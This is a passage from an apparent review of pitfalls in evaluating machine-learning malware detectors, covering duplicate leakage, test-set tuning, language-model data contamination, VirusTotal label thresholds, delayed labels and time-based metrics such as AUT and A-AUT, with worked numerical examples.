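The amount of leakage also depends on how researchers represent a program. When Larson and Leach represented the MOTIF programs by static features, such as header fields and imported functions, only 2.2% were near-duplicates, compared with 19.7% when they used images. Removing the near-duplicates from the feature data did not reduce performance. Researchers therefore have to look for duplicates in the data the detector receives, because they can't determine the number from file hashes or another representation of the same files.

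### Duplicate Android apps

Studies of Android detectors differ on how much duplicate samples affect accuracy. Larson and Leach cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues in which removing duplicates left the accuracy of supervised detectors largely unchanged.

Molina-Coronado and colleagues also found small, mixed effects. They treated two apps of the same class as duplicates if both called the same API functions equally often. Keeping one app from each group of duplicates reduced their malware from 4,800 samples to 2,588 and their goodware from 4,800 to 4,291. They compared eight detectors on random splits with equal amounts of malware and goodware. Drebin's F1 score fell from 0.955 to 0.933 and MaMaDroid's from 0.923 to 0.913, but five of the eight detectors improved.

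Removing duplicates had two opposing effects in this experiment. Large groups of copies can dominate training, so a detector trained without them may learn more about rare malware. Removing copies from the test set can lower its score, because recognising one program no longer counts as many correct answers. When Molina-Coronado and colleagues trained without duplicates and changed only the test set, six of the eight detectors scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower without the copies.

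Liu, Caragea and colleagues found much larger effects in time-ordered tests. They first retested a system by Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) that is retrained each month after experts label the apps it is least certain about. The system uses Drebin's features, which represent each app as a row of ones and zeros, so they counted a test app as leaked if its row matched a training app's exactly. About 10% to 40% of the test apps in APIGraph were leaked, as were 10% to 30% of those in another collection, drawn from AndroZoo.

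They removed the leaked apps from the test but left training unchanged. Removing apps can change the share of malware in the test, which affects F1, so they also reported balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of goodware correctly classified as benign. With 50 newly labelled apps a month, the system's balanced accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.90 on APIGraph and from 0.85 to 0.72 on AndroZoo. On AndroZoo, the share of malware it missed rose from 30% to 56%. The system still had the best F1 score, but its lead over the next best shrank from 0.16 to 0.03.

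In the second experiment by Liu, Caragea and colleagues, the duplicates changed which detector scored higher. They compared a random forest with a graph neural network, which analyses the possible paths through an app's code. They used Google Play apps, 6% of them malware, and ran eight time-ordered tests. In many of these, more than half the test apps had an identical or almost identical counterpart in the training data. The table gives averages over the eight tests, calculated from their results.

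| Detector | Malware missed, all apps | Malware missed, leaked apps removed | Balanced accuracy, all apps | Balanced accuracy, leaked apps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 14% | 64% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Graph neural network | 18% | 45% | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The random forest had higher balanced accuracy than the graph neural network in all eight tests with the complete data, but the graph neural network was ahead in seven after the removal.

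The two teams asked different questions, which may explain much of the disagreement. Molina-Coronado and colleagues kept one app from every group, so their test set still included common kinds of malware. Liu, Caragea and colleagues removed every test app with a counterpart in training, leaving only unfamiliar apps. Those apps may be harder to classify for reasons other than lacking a copy in training. To measure how much the copies helped, researchers would have to remove them from the training set, retrain the detector, and test it on the same apps as before.

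### When real malware repeats itself

Malware authors reuse their programs, so a detector in use will also scan near-copies of its training samples. A test without any near-copies can therefore understate how well the detector would perform in practice.

Suppose a detector catches 98% of malware that has a copy in its training set and 50% of other malware. If 40% of the malware it encounters in use has such a copy, its recall will be 69%. A random split in which 80% of the test malware has a copy would overstate recall at 88%, and a test in which none does would understate it at 50%.

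The right way to handle repeated samples therefore depends on how the data is split. A random split gives a detector training copies of test programs that it could not have had in time, as the MOTIF experiment illustrates. In a time-ordered test, the repeats are older programs that were still in use or had been released again. If repeats make up the same proportion of the dataset as of real traffic, keeping them better predicts the accuracy of a detector that works alone.

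Liu, Caragea and colleagues accept that a detector has to judge every app, but they argue that its performance on unfamiliar apps matters more. Malware in the training set is already known, and methods that need fewer resources, such as signatures, which match known pieces of code, can catch it. Machine learning is therefore useful mainly for the malware those methods miss.

They tested this argument by imitating such a combined system. For each app, the system looked for matching apps in the training set and used their most common label. It used the trained detector only when there was no match. On the complete test data, the combination with the graph neural network performed better than both the combination with the random forest and the random forest alone. A company that already uses signatures might therefore choose the wrong detector if it compared only the overall scores.

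Looking up an identical image in the training set doesn't always give the right label for a test image. In MaleX, a collection of about a million Windows programs, Larson and Leach found 17,317 images in groups of identical images that came from both malware and harmless programs. A classifier that uses only the images can't label all of them correctly.

Researchers can avoid choosing between the two views by reporting recall separately for test malware with and without a near-copy in the training set, along with the size of each group. Readers can then estimate the recall for their own setting from the share of malware there that has a near-copy in the training set.

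### Preparing the data before splitting it

Before training, researchers turn files into numbers and often discard less useful features. If they use the whole dataset for this, the test files influence the detector even when there are no duplicates. Arp, Quiring and colleagues describe two common cases. One is tf-idf, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a file but rare in the collection. The other is neural embeddings, which represent words or pieces of code as lists of numbers learned from their contexts. In both cases, strings that occur only in later malware can affect the numbers used to train the detector.

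Neither method needs labels showing which files are malware, which limits the damage. Feature selection can do more harm because it often uses those labels. For example, a dataset might contain 100 apps, half of them malware, and 10,000 strings that have nothing to do with malicious behaviour, each occurring in a random half of the apps. By chance, about 18 of the strings would match the labels of at least 65 apps, where a match means that the string occurs in a malicious app or is absent from a harmless one.

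Suppose a researcher selects these 18 strings and only then sets aside 20 apps for testing. Each string will match about 66% of the test labels on average, because the researcher also used the test apps to select the strings. A majority vote among the strings would classify about 90% of the test apps correctly. If the researcher had selected strings using only the 80 training apps, the expected accuracy would be 50%.

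The remedy is to split the data first, then prepare it using only the training files. Molina-Coronado and colleagues did this, keeping the test apps out of feature extraction, preprocessing and feature selection.

### Choosing the best result on the test set

Most learning algorithms have settings, called hyperparameters, that the developer chooses, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Developers usually try many combinations. If they compare the combinations on the test set and report the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

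Suppose a developer builds 100 detectors that would each catch 80% of malware in the long run, and tests them on the same 200 malicious files. A detector's score would typically differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points. If the detectors' errors are independent, the best one would score about 87%, but it would still be expected to catch only 80% of new malicious files. With 20,000 malicious files in the test, the best score would be only about 81%. Real variants of one detector make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller than in this example.

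The same applies to the alarm threshold. Arp, Quiring and colleagues recommend choosing both on a separate validation set. This makes the flaw one of the easiest to avoid. In a time-ordered experiment, the validation set should come from the period between training and testing. Chen, Ding and Wagner, for example, first trained on apps from 2012, tuned their system on the first half of 2013 and tested it from July 2013.

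Small overlaps between tuning and test data still occur. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a Windows malware detector on programs from September 2019. They chose its settings using programs from October 2019, but also counted that month among the 12 test months. The other 11 months came later, so the overlap can have had only a limited effect on the average.

It is unclear whether test samples leaked into the tuning of another detector, AsmRAG. Karbab chose its alarm thresholds on a validation set. To set which functions the detector ignores as ordinary library code, Karbab compared seven values and chose the one with the highest final F1 score, 0.960. Karbab does not say, when describing this choice, which programs the scores came from. Even if they came from the test programs, the choice probably raised the reported score only slightly, since the neighbouring values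 scored 0.958 and 0.955.

Test snooping can also happen slowly, in a way that a validation set can't prevent. When many researchers use the same public dataset, they learn which methods work on it and build on them. The test files then influence the design of new detectors, even if each research group keeps its own training and test data apart. Arp, Quiring and colleagues therefore advise testing on recent data as well as on well-known datasets.

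### Language models that may have read about the test malware

Some recent detectors use large language models, which are trained on text and code gathered up to a cutoff date. This training data may include the source code of the test malware or security reports about it. Even if a researcher splits the dataset correctly by date, the model may already have been trained on this material.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security for this and other kinds of data leakage. They judged leakage to be present in all or part of 20 papers and likely in another 27. They called it likely when, for example, the test data were online before the model's cutoff date but there was no proof that the model had learned from them.

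They also measured the effect of deliberate leakage by adding part of the test set to the training data of CodeT5+, a language model for code that they trained to find security flaws in programs. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and larger shares raised it almost in proportion. This shows how much labelled test samples can raise the score when they leak into the final stage of training. It is weaker evidence about a model whose much larger original training data included the same code without labels.

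Evertz and colleagues found no evidence of leakage in the second case. They gave seven language models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes from a public dataset of security flaws. None of the models completed any of them, even approximately. However, a model may retain useful facts from a text it can't reproduce. In malware detection, an association between a certain web address and a known malware family might be enough.

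Saul and colleagues ran a more direct test with malware. Their system has Google's Gemini 3 write rules that detect malicious behaviour, based on reports of what programs did when run in isolation. Their main dataset, BODMAS, appeared years before the model's cutoff date of January 2025, so Gemini could have learned about those programs. They therefore collected malware first seen in 2026. They had Gemini 3.1, which has the same cutoff, write new rules from 4,307 samples, then tested the rules on another 589. Recall was 93.9%, compared with 94.2% on BODMAS.

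The similar recall makes it unlikely that the rules depended mainly on remembered malware, but the comparison has limits. With 589 samples, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The BODMAS test covered the 12 months after training, whereas Saul and colleagues drew both parts of the new collection from 2026 malware and don't describe the split as time-ordered. This could have made the new test easier and hidden some drop in recall. They also had no new goodware, so they could not check the false-positive rate. They retested only the rules, but the full system also uses Gemini to judge some programs directly, where remembered facts might help more.

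Leakage through a language model is possible in AsmRAG but has not been demonstrated. Karbab split the programs by date, but Qwen3-Embedding, the language model that converts their functions into numbers, came out in 2025 and was trained on large amounts of code. In a separate test of how well AsmRAG handles disguised malware, Karbab used malware compiled from a public source-code repository, which could have been in the model's training data. However, the model only measures similarity, and the labels come from the reference collection, so it is uncertain how much prior exposure would help.

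Evertz and colleagues recommend testing on data from after the language model's training cutoff. If a dataset includes samples from before and after the cutoff, researchers can compare the scores for the two periods. A lower score after the cutoff may indicate leakage, but concept drift can also cause it. Testing a detector without a language model on the same two periods would help separate the two causes, because leakage through a language model's training data can't affect that detector's score.

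## Uncertain labels and the removal of hard samples

Most malware labels come from the votes of antivirus engines on VirusTotal. For example, a researcher might count a file as malware if at least four engines flag it and as goodware if none does. Files with one to three detections then belong to neither class, and researchers often leave out this "grayware". Labeling files by such a threshold therefore also removes from the test the files on which the engines disagreed.

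### How removing files raises the score

In the following invented example, a detector scans 10,000 apps, of which 1,000 are really malicious.

| Apps | Number | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, at least four engines | 600 | 540 |
| Malicious, one to three engines | 400 | 160 |
| Harmless, one to three engines | 200 | 60 |
| Harmless, no engine | 8,800 | 88 |

On all the apps, the detector has a recall of 0.70, a precision of 0.83 and an F1 score of 0.76. If the researcher drops the 600 apps with one to three detections, recall rises to 0.90, precision to 0.86 and F1 to 0.88, although the detector and its verdicts have not changed.

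The example assumes that apps on which antivirus engines disagree are also harder for the detector to classify. This is likely, because the detector was trained on the engines' labels. If it detected malware equally well regardless of how many engines flagged the app, removing the uncertain apps would not change its recall.

### The dispute over grayware

Pendlebury and colleagues used the thresholds in the example, zero detections for goodware and at least four for malware, and left out the grayware in between, which made up about 13% of the apps in AndroZoo. They did this because each detector's developers had designed its features with a particular threshold in mind, so counting grayware as either class could unfairly disadvantage some detectors. This is a good reason to exclude grayware when comparing detectors, but a weaker one when estimating performance in use, because a scanner has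 to classify grayware too.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues argue that researchers may clean the training labels but must not remove samples with uncertain labels from the test data. One of their examples of selective snooping is removing apps that too few antivirus engines flag. When a new app reaches a scanner, nobody knows how many engines will eventually flag it, so the scanner can't skip doubtful apps. Their own experiment on app markets used only malware with at least ten detections, so its recall figures apply to widely recognised malware.

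Keeping the uncertain apps creates a different problem, because the researcher has no reliable labels for scoring the detector on them. In the example we know which of the 600 apps are malicious, but a real researcher wouldn't. Counting all 600 as malware would give an F1 score of 0.74, and counting them all as goodware would give 0.75. Both are slightly below the true 0.76, but much closer to it than the 0.88 from the test that leaves the uncertain apps out.

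Some datasets record how doubtful a label is. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a collection of macOS software, assigns undetected files levels of confidence based on signs of trustworthiness, rather than counting them all as harmless. It excludes files with revoked certificates or developers linked to abuse. Researchers can use the confidence levels to check whether a detector's false alarms fall mainly on files that may be malware.

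### Two, four or fifteen detections

Chow and colleagues calculated that a threshold of four excludes over 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one engine flags. This figure is much higher than 13% mainly because it is a share of flagged apps only, and no engine flags the large majority of apps. A researcher who follows the usual rule therefore discards more than half of the possible malware before the test begins.

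To measure the effect, they imitated the sampling of the APIGraph and Transcendent collections with thresholds of 2, 4 and 15. They kept the number of malicious apps per month the same and drew each sample three times. The table gives the AUT (here, the F1 score averaged over the test period) for HCC, a detector that uses malware family labels to separate the classes more clearly.

| Collection and period | Original | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 15 |
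|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph, whole test | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 | Original |
| APIGraph, last 18 months | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.79 | Original |
| Transcendent, yearly average | 0.46 | 0.45 | Original | 0.50 |

On APIGraph, lowering the threshold from 15 to 4 did not make a significant difference over the whole test, but lowering it to 2 did. On Transcendent, neither change was significant. One month in Transcendent has only 75 samples. Without that month, the score at a threshold of 15 was 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the original. The 0.56 had a standard deviation of 0.13, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

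The lower score on APIGraph could mean that malware with few detections is harder to recognise, or that some of these apps are harmless. A detector that correctly passes harmless apps would then appear to miss malware. If HCC had a precision and recall of 0.84 and passed all the mislabelled apps, about one in seven malware labels would have to be wrong to lower its score to 0.77, and almost three in ten to lower it to 0.68. These results can't be used to separate the two explanations, but an analyst could do so by examining a few hundred apps with two or three detections. The mix of markets may also have changed with the threshold.

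Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2, because it keeps more of the original population and earlier research had found it to be the lowest stable choice. Zhu, Shi and colleagues measured this stability in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020) by having VirusTotal rescan 14,423 new Windows files every day for more than a year. They found that 42% of the files changed class at least once with a threshold of 1, compared with only 3% with a threshold of 2. Yet of the 115 papers using VirusTotal that they surveyed, 50 used a threshold of 1.

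A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues also tested the engines on 356 files whose true class they knew. Low thresholds, from 2 to 15 engines, worked well for ordinary harmless programs but not for harmless programs that had been obfuscated, meaning that a tool had deliberately made their code hard to read. Legitimate developers also use such tools to protect their software. Some groups of engines give nearly identical verdicts, so two detections may provide no more evidence than one. Joyce and colleagues guard against this in EMBER2024 by requiring detections from five products with no known business or data-sharing relationship.

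*MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a threshold of 4 engines. It reports that requiring more engines makes labels more reliable but greatly reduces recall. A threshold of 2 gives a more representative test, but nobody has shown that its labels are equally reliable for Android. Researchers can avoid relying on a single threshold by reporting recall separately for malware with 2 or 3 detections, 4 to 14, and 15 or more. A detector that does well only in the last group mostly finds malware that antivirus products already detect widely.

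### Training on labels from the future

Antivirus engines often miss new malware at first and detect it only later. Suppose a new family appears in January and no engine flags it. A detector trained in February on the labels available then learns to classify the family as harmless. By autumn, most engines recognise it. If a researcher then repeats the experiment with the corrected labels, the February detector learns that the family is malicious and catches its later variants. The experiment still meets C1 because the files are in the right order, but it trains the detector on labels that did not exist in February.

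Miller and colleagues measured this effect on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. In early 2015, they requested new scans for programs with fewer than ten detections and used the results as final labels. They retrained their detector every week and tested it on the following week's files. They varied only the training and always scored the detector against the final labels, which is legitimate because using more accurate labels for scoring doesn't help the detector.

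| Files | Training labels | Malware caught at a false-positive rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Final | 92% |
| Time-ordered | Final | 91% |
| Time-ordered | Available at the time | 72% |

Putting the files in chronological order lowered detection by only one percentage point, presumably because weekly retraining kept the training data recent. Doing the same for the labels lowered it by another 19 points, so a researcher who corrected only the order of the files would have greatly underestimated the effect of time.

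Faster labelling would recover part of the loss. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 76% of malware with the labels available at the time. This rose to 80% when Miller and colleagues revealed each file's final label four weeks after its first submission, and to 84% when they revealed it after one week. These gains are upper limits, since the engines may need much longer to recognise a file.

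Pendlebury and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' finding that detections become stable after about a year. They stopped collecting apps in December 2016, partly to give detections time to stabilize. Because they describe one label per app, their detectors probably trained on stable labels too, so even their time-ordered scores may be somewhat too high.

The size of the effect may differ in other collections. Among the programs that VirusTotal scanned more than once, Miller and colleagues found that 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scan, while only 0.25% lost at least five. The files that Zhu and colleagues followed in 2018 and 2019 rarely changed class at a threshold of two detections, so their final labels would contain less information from the future. The two samples are hard to compare, though, because Zhu and colleagues chose about equal numbers of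 files with and without a detection on the first day. For Android, Haque and colleagues found that detection counts both rose and fell over the years.

Waiting does not settle every engine's verdict. Zhu and colleagues found that after 50 days, all 65 engines had reached verdicts that held until the end of the study for only 9% of files. More than half of the changes reversed the next day. A combined label is steadier because these changes often cancel out. The practical solution is to keep two labels for each file, one from the time of training and a later one for scoring. This requires a record of past scans, but 104 of the 115 surveyed papers used a single snapshot.

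### When analysts can't keep up

*Towards more realistic evaluations* (Botacin and Gomes, 2024) examines a related delay in labeling new files. A security company needs correct labels to retrain its detector, and these come from human analysts or from sandboxes, isolated systems that run a file and record what it does. Both have limited capacity, so files wait in a queue.

Botacin and Gomes simulated such queues with the Drebin collection, which they sorted by first appearance on VirusTotal and divided into 250 periods of 500 apps. A random forest classified the apps, and one of two drift detectors triggered retraining when the forest's errors suggested that the software had changed. They measured the harm as exposure, which counts a malicious app once for every period in which the forest missed it.

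With one drift detector, exposure was 50% higher when labels arrived 81 periods late than when they arrived immediately. With the other, a delay of 61 periods had the same effect. Longer delays made retraining useless. Exposure rose by up to 75% when the queue was limited and only the apps the classifier was least confident about were sent for analysis.

Provisional labels from a second classifier reduced the damage. With these labels, the company could cut its analysis capacity to 70% of the incoming apps without a noticeable rise in exposure, but at 40% the labels no longer helped.

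These experiments show how a delay can do harm, but not how much it does in practice. Botacin and Gomes chose the delays themselves because they found no reliable figures from antivirus companies, and a period could stand for a day or an hour. They cite a study in which half of the antivirus products took around 19 days to respond to new malware. If a period is a day, 19 days is well below the 61 or 81 periods that produced the 50% increase. Exposure also adds up repeated misses, so a 75% increase in exposure doesn't mean that recall would fall by 75%.

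### Labels from expert reports

Researchers can avoid voting by using files that experts have analysed. For *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps from 276 reports and blog posts by 42 security companies and independent analysts. Each report had to name the malware family and identify the exact file. They discarded four apps because they could not resolve disagreements between reports.

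They then compared the experts' family names with those from automatic sources. Among the apps that each source named, the antivirus company Kaspersky disagreed with the experts on 55%. AVClass2 and ClarAVy, two programs that combine the names given by many engines, disagreed on 43% and 37%. On 25% of the apps that both programs named, they agreed with each other but not with the experts. Agreement between tools that draw on the same engines is therefore poor evidence that a label is right.

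Bai and colleagues also trained two family classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the experts' names. Accuracy was about 97% with expert labels but about 60% with the best automatic ones. Part of this loss came from differences in naming, because the score fell less, from about 0.97 to between 0.86 and 0.87, on a measure that checks only whether related apps are grouped together. Labeling errors also affect the family overlap discussed earlier, because researchers calculate it from automatic family names.

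The results are much less informative about separating malware from goodware. The dataset contains no goodware, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. AVClass2 and ClarAVy each treated only 37 of the 8,172 apps (0.5%) as undetected. The engines therefore recognised nearly all these apps as malware, even when they disagreed about the family.

Expert reports also seem to favour well-known malware. Two companies, Zimperium and Lookout, supplied just over half of the apps, and the ten largest families account for 52% of them. Even in the family with the fewest detections, apps averaged 13 each. A threshold of four detections would have kept almost the whole dataset, so the dataset can't replace the grayware that the threshold removes elsewhere.

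However, malware that is well known today may have been hard to detect when it appeared. Companies may have added detection for it to their products only after reading the reports, and 28% of the apps appeared in a report more than a year after their first submission to VirusTotal. Some apps in the Gigabud family still had no detections. Researchers could use the dataset to test recall on confirmed malware, as long as they don't treat the result as typical of all malware.

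### When wrong labels raise or lower a score

Wrong labels inflate the score when training and test data contain the same mistakes. Suppose a test set contains 100 malicious apps, 20 of them from a family that the antivirus engines always miss and that is therefore labeled harmless. A detector trained on the engines' labels learns to classify this family as harmless and catches 76 of the other 80 apps. Its measured recall is 76 / 80, or 0.95, but its real recall is 0.76. Miller and colleagues describe a similar circularity for antivirus products. When an engine wrongly flags a harmless file, its vote makes a malware label more likely, and the mistake may then count as a correct detection.

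Mistakes that occur only in the test labels usually lower the score. For example, a perfect detector might be tested on 1,000 malicious and 9,000 harmless apps. If 50 of the malicious apps and 90 of the harmless ones are mislabeled, the detector appears to raise 50 false alarms and miss 90 malicious apps, so its F1 score is 0.93 instead of 1. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) warns that inaccurate labels may lead researchers to dismiss promising detectors or trust poor ones.

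Random mistakes in the training labels can do more damage. Arp, Quiring and colleagues flipped 9.7% of the labels in the Drebin training data and left the test labels alone. Recall rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.94, but precision fell from 0.90 to 0.34. These figures give an F1 for the malware class of 0.91 before the change and 0.50 after it. (The published F1 scores, 0.955 and 0.727, seem to be averages over both classes.) Precision suffers because harmless apps are much more common than malicious ones. In a set of 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, for example, flipping 9.7% of the labels leaves about 90 malicious apps labelled as malware and adds about 87 harmless ones.

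An automatic method for finding suspicious labels repaired most of this damage. It detected 84% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the others, and precision recovered to 0.89. Real mistakes may be harder to find, because they follow patterns. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) also flips labels, from 10% to 80% of them, to test how well a detector copes with noise. Bai and colleagues found that such tests can be too mild. When they replaced family labels at random, as often as Kaspersky disagreed with the experts, one classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 81%. It fell to 54% when the replacements followed Kaspersky's typical confusions.

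Arp, Quiring and colleagues recommend manually checking the labels of either the detector's false positives or a random sample. The random sample is safer because it can include mistakes that the detector and the antivirus engines share. Someone who checks only false positives can find malware that the engines missed, but not these shared mistakes, because the detector's verdict matches the label.

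## Scoring a detector over time

A time-ordered test gives a detector one F1 score per test month, so a two-year test produces 24 scores. To rank detectors, researchers must reduce these to a single number. Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the Area Under Time (AUT) for this purpose, and most of the averages quoted so far for time-ordered tests are AUTs.

### Area Under Time

Imagine a graph of a detector's monthly scores, with straight lines joining neighbouring months. The AUT is the area under those lines, divided by the distance from the first month to the last:

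AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × sum of (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of test periods, usually months, and f(k) is the score in period k, usually F1 but it can also be precision or recall. An AUT of 1 requires a perfect score in every period.

The following table gives monthly F1 scores for two invented detectors.

| Detector | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
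|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the falling detector, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and their mean, the AUT, is 0.6. The steady detector has the same AUT, as would a detector that improved from 0.3 to 0.9. But a company that replaces its detector every two months should prefer the falling one, which averages 0.8 in that time. A company that can't replace its detector should prefer the steady one, which scores twice as high by the fourth month.

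The AUT measures average performance during a period in which decay may occur, although Pendlebury and colleagues describe it as a measure of robustness to decay. They suggested also using the slope of the curve to tell apart detectors with similar AUTs. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) reports Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months. This slope is −0.2 per month for the falling detector and 0 for the steady one. The slope can't replace the AUT, because a detector that always scores 0.1 also has a slope of 0.

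#### Why the first and last months count half

The first and last months of a test have half the weight of the others in the AUT, because each belongs to only one pair of neighbouring months instead of two. In a four-month test, the two middle months count for a third of the AUT each and the outer months for a sixth each. A detector with monthly scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has an ordinary average of 0.60 but an AUT of 0.57.

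Over 24 months, AUT usually differs negligibly from an ordinary average, but the difference can matter in short tests. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that ranks detectors by their AUT over four rounds of apps from 2020 to 2022. An ageing detector is likely to do worst in the last round, which contains the newest apps, yet that round counts for only a sixth of the result.

#### Monthly and cumulative scores

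Researchers can also calculate each month's score from all verdicts since the start of the test. If every month contributes equally to this score, the falling detector has cumulative scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The area under this curve is 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the monthly scores, although the verdicts are the same. The steady detector stays at 0.6. Cumulative scores therefore favour detectors that start well and then decay, because their good early verdicts count in every later month.

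Pendlebury and colleagues prefer monthly scores and ask researchers to state clearly when an AUT is based on cumulative ones. A cumulative curve can be useful for showing a smoothed trend.

### How the ranking changed

The ranking of the three detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues retested changed as the test conditions became more realistic. The table gives F1 scores for the random splits and AUTs for the time-ordered tests. The last row comes from Kan and colleagues, who used the larger collection and dropped MaMaDroid.

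| Test | MaMaDroid | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, original apps | 0.99 | 0.94 | – |
| Random split, new apps with 10% malware | 0.83 | 0.91 | Similar to Drebin |
| 24 months in time order | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 48 months in time order | – | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Someone who chose a detector by its published score would have picked MaMaDroid, which was the worst of the three under realistic conditions. Testing on a random split with a realistic share of malware would have ruled out MaMaDroid but shown no reason to prefer either of the other two. DeepDrebin led when the detectors were tested over two years, but no longer led when the test period was extended to four.

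Kan and colleagues also calculated the AUT for shorter windows within the four years, and these figures show why the winner depended on the length of the test. Drebin was ahead by 0.03 to 0.05 in the first three quarters, and DeepDrebin was ahead by up to 0.09 in the next four. In the last two years, Drebin was ahead by at least 0.02 in six of the eight quarters, and the two were about level in the others. A nine-month test would therefore have favoured Drebin, while a two-year test happened to include DeepDrebin's best period and little of what followed.

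The shorter windows also show a decline that the four-year average hides. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over the whole period, but it fell from 0.75 in the first quarter to 0.14 in the last. DeepDrebin ended at 0.13. Neither detector was of much use by then, which an average of about 0.5 does not show.

DeepDrebin's lead over Drebin across the first two years may also have been smaller in the larger collection. Kan and colleagues give DeepDrebin's AUT for the first 24 months as 0.64 in one table and 0.62 in another, compared with 0.61 for Drebin. The 0.62 fits better with DeepDrebin's yearly scores of 0.69 and 0.55, which average 0.62.

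Drebin's two-year AUT was 0.58 in the first study and 0.61 in the second. Both groups sampled AndroZoo for the same years and followed the same three constraints, but Kan and colleagues reduced Drebin's features to the 10,000 most important. A difference of 0.03 between papers can therefore arise without an improvement in the detector.

### Two collections that obey the same rules

Much larger differences can arise when the collections come from different research groups. APIGraph and Transcendent both satisfy TESSERACT's constraints on the order of samples (C1), matching periods (C2) and a realistic share of malware (C3). Chow and colleagues restricted APIGraph to 2014–2018, the years that Transcendent covers, which left collections of similar size (241,611 and 259,230 apps). They trained five detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the following year. The table gives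 the mean of the four AUTs.

| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Ramda | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Every detector scored 0.16 to 0.20 higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent. MalScan, the weakest detector on APIGraph, scored as high there as the best detectors did on Transcendent. If one paper had tested MalScan on APIGraph and another had tested HCC on Transcendent, a reader comparing the two figures would have thought the detectors equally good, even though HCC scored at least 0.16 higher than MalScan when both were tested on the same apps.

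The three constraints leave several decisions open. The two collections differ in their app markets and VirusTotal thresholds, and earlier sections showed that both can affect scores. They also date apps differently. APIGraph uses the date an app was first submitted to VirusTotal, and Transcendent uses the date it was built. Chow and colleagues studied these differences one at a time, so it remains unclear how much each contributes to the gap.

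### Temporal luck

Even within one collection, a detector's score depends on which year the researcher uses for training, an effect Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. A time-ordered split can give a high score because the training data happen to be unusually useful or because the software changes little during the test period. The table breaks down the Transcendent averages by year for four of the detectors.

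| Detector | Train 2014, test 2015 | Train 2015, test 2016 | Train 2016, test 2017 | Train 2017, test 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Ramda | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

When trained on data from 2015, MalScan had an AUT of 0.42, low enough that a researcher would have dismissed it. When trained on data from 2017, it scored 0.83, the best of the four and also better than HCC. Both tests satisfy all three constraints and use the same collection, and each covers one year.

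Scores on APIGraph varied less for all five detectors. DeepDrebin's ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 and Ramda's from 0.59 to 0.81. Ramda scored lowest in the last year, which was the only time any of these four detectors scored lower on APIGraph than on Transcendent.

Some of the variation in scores on Transcendent may come from the way its creators collected it, rather than from changes in Android malware. They sampled the apps from 2014 to 2016 in mid-2017 and those from 2017 and 2018 in early 2019. Drebin, DeepDrebin and Ramda did worst when trained on 2016 and tested on 2017, which combines apps from the two rounds of sampling. All four detectors scored highest on the next test, where both years came from the same round. APIGraph has no comparable dip in 2017. This explanation is untested, but if it is correct, a sampling decision can look like a sudden change in malware.

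### Averaging over several splits

To reduce the influence of one lucky year, Chow and colleagues propose the Average Area Under Time (A-AUT). It consists of two numbers:

A-AUT = (mean of AUT₁ to AUTₖ, standard deviation of AUT₁ to AUTₖ)

Each AUT comes from a different time-ordered split of the same collection. With six years of data and one-year windows, for example, a researcher would train on the first year and test on the second, then train on the second and test on the third, and so on, for five splits. The researcher trains a new detector for each split, so every split satisfies C1.

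Drebin's four AUTs on Transcendent were 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.72 and their standard deviation is 0.06, so Drebin's A-AUT is (0.72, 0.06). DeepDrebin's is (0.70, 0.10). Chow and colleagues conclude that Drebin did slightly better than DeepDrebin on this collection and was more stable.

The evidence that Drebin is better on average is weak. It was ahead by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08 in the first three splits and behind by 0.02 in the last, so most of its advantage comes from the third split. Its average lead is about as large as the standard error, and four other years could easily have reversed it. Chow and colleagues ask researchers to publish the separate AUTs when detectors have similar averages.

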